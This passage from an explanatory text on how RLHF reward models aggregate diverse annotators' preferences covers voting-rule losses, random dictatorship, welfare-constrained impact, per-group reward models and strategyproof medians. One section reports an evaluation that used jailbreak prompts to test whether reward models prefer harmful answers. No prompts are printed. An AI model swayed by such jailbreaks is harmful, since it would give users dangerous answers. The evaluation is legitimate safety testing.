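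The example has three outputs in a cycle, each beating the next two thirds of the time. With one yes-or-no feature, the model can't distinguish two of the outputs, and the preferences visible to it average out to ties. With two features, it distinguishes all three, but by symmetry its best fit scores them equally. The model predicts 50% for every pair in both cases, and its total loss is the same, about 0.057 per comparison, so the extra feature only moves the loss from one part to the other.

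In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with a medium number of features. The trade-off alone probably doesn't explain this. A reward model with unlimited data and a flexible way to turn features into scores could ignore the extra features, so adding them couldn't raise the lowest achievable loss.

### Losses built from other voting rules

The Borda result depends on the loss function, so a developer can change the voting rule by changing the loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design smooth losses for two other rules. The Copeland rule ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. For Kemeny, the loss on a single comparison is

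$$\sigma\!\left(-\frac{r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser})}{\tau}\right)$$

When τ is small, this loss is close to 1 if the scores contradict the annotator and close to 0 if they agree, so the size of the gap between the scores stops mattering. In the example with P, Q, R and S, the loss would be lowest for the ranking R, Q, S, P, which respects the unanimous preference. Because the loss isn't convex, the theorem of Ge and colleagues doesn't apply, but training may also get stuck in a poor solution.

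In synthetic tests with five to nine outputs and annotators from several groups, the Bradley–Terry loss often failed to pick the output that beat all the others. The Kemeny loss always picked it, and the Copeland loss did so when the majorities were stable. Both losses are designed to pick that output, so the tests mainly confirm that they work as intended. An and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with them. Neither loss would help agent 3 at sensitivity 10, because A wins both of its majority contests.

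Some developers already use the Copeland rule without choosing it. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often reduce several annotators' answers to a majority label before fitting the reward model, which turns the Borda ranking into a Copeland one.

### Pooled training as a randomly chosen annotator

The Borda result describes which output has the highest score. A chatbot behaves differently if it chooses between outputs with the probabilities the reward model predicts. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study this case for decisions between two options, when each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that pooled RLHF gives every person the same expected reward as drawing a random annotator for each decision and following that annotator's choice. This follows from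 the same matching of totals as in the Borda proof, applied to features instead of outputs.

If annotators always choose their preferred option, and each has the same chance of labelling any decision, this amounts to random dictatorship, which never rewards lying. But the result holds only if the mix of decisions is the same in training and in use, and the developer doesn't push the chatbot towards the highest score. As before, the Borda ranking can reward lying.

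Random dictatorship can also fall arbitrarily far short of the best possible total welfare. It usually picks the majority's favorite option, even when most people prefer it only slightly and a few would suffer badly from it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues simplify the choice between such methods by describing a chatbot by its "impact". This is a list of numbers showing how much of each feature the chatbot's decisions deliver compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by that person's weight on the feature. The possible impacts form a convex set, so finding the one with the highest total welfare is a linear problem, even with a minimum welfare for each person. The solution with minimums maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. Raising a common minimum as far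 as possible gives the best outcome for the worst-off person.

They tested this on preferences over chatbot answers from 2,387 annotators, using 15 features. Pooled RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising total welfare each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. When a minimum was set, nobody fell below it. Average welfare dropped as the minimum rose, mostly because protecting a small number of people greatly reduced everyone else's welfare. In this dataset and three others, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the maximum total welfare, so the extreme case above didn't arise.

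### Keeping the annotators apart

To protect particular people, a developer has to know who made each judgement, and pooling the judgements discards that information. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to one annotator's choices recovers that annotator's rewards, up to a constant and a scale, if the annotator compares the same outputs many times with some noise. Developers can therefore fit a reward model to each group of similar annotators and decide afterwards how to combine the scores. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) trains the chatbot to raise the score of the group that is worst off.

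The same choice arises in federated preference learning, where each group keeps its comparisons on its own machines. If the groups send a server updates to one shared reward model, the result approximates a fit to the pooled data, Borda ranking included, so privacy alone doesn't help a minority. If they send separate scores, the server can use any rule it likes. In the three-agent example, with each agent as its own group and a sensitivity of 10, the results are:

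| Method | Choice | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for all comparisons | A | 0.80 | 0 |
| Highest average of the separate scores | C | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Highest minimum of the separate scores | C | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Highest median of the separate scores | A | 0.80 | 0 |
| Favourite of a randomly drawn group | A two thirds of the time, B one third | 0.57 | 0.30 |

Separate scores bring back the problem of units. An agent's fitted scores can be close together because its preferences are weak or because its choices are inconsistent, and the server can't tell which. Taking the minimum also requires a common zero, so the table sets each agent's zero at its average score over the three arms.

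If each user gets a separate answer, the server doesn't have to combine the scores, and every agent can have the answer it prefers. Halpern and colleagues mention methods that place a new user among known types after a few comparisons, but warn that personal models may reinforce what people already believe.

Developers don't always know which groups exist. Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without labels showing which criterion applied. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

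| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, bottom 1% point of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each output by the low end of its range, which penalises an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other. This resembles looking after the worst-off group without knowing who is in it. Using the average of the range did worse than using a single score. The experiment covered two objectives instead of groups of people, and tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

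Asking each annotator for a second comparison can also reveal hidden groups. If half of all choices favour X over Y, the annotators may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer X and half strongly prefer Y. One comparison each can't distinguish these cases. But if each annotator compares X and Y twice, indifferent annotators will contradict themselves half the time, while those with strong preferences almost never will. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences, and so to maximise Nash welfare or any other objective.

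Averaging separate scores also encourages exaggeration, as adding up reported rewards did. The Median-of-MLEs, a learner that Kleine Buening and colleagues proposed in 2026, limits this by replacing the average with a median. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe it as approximately strategyproof, meaning that annotators can gain at most a little by lying. In the three-agent example, C's lead over A is −0.2 for agents 1 and 2 and 0.6 for agent 3. The median is −0.2, and would stay there even if agent 3 reported a lead of 60. Agent 3 therefore can't gain by exaggerating, but the much greater strength of its honest preference for C doesn't affect the result either.
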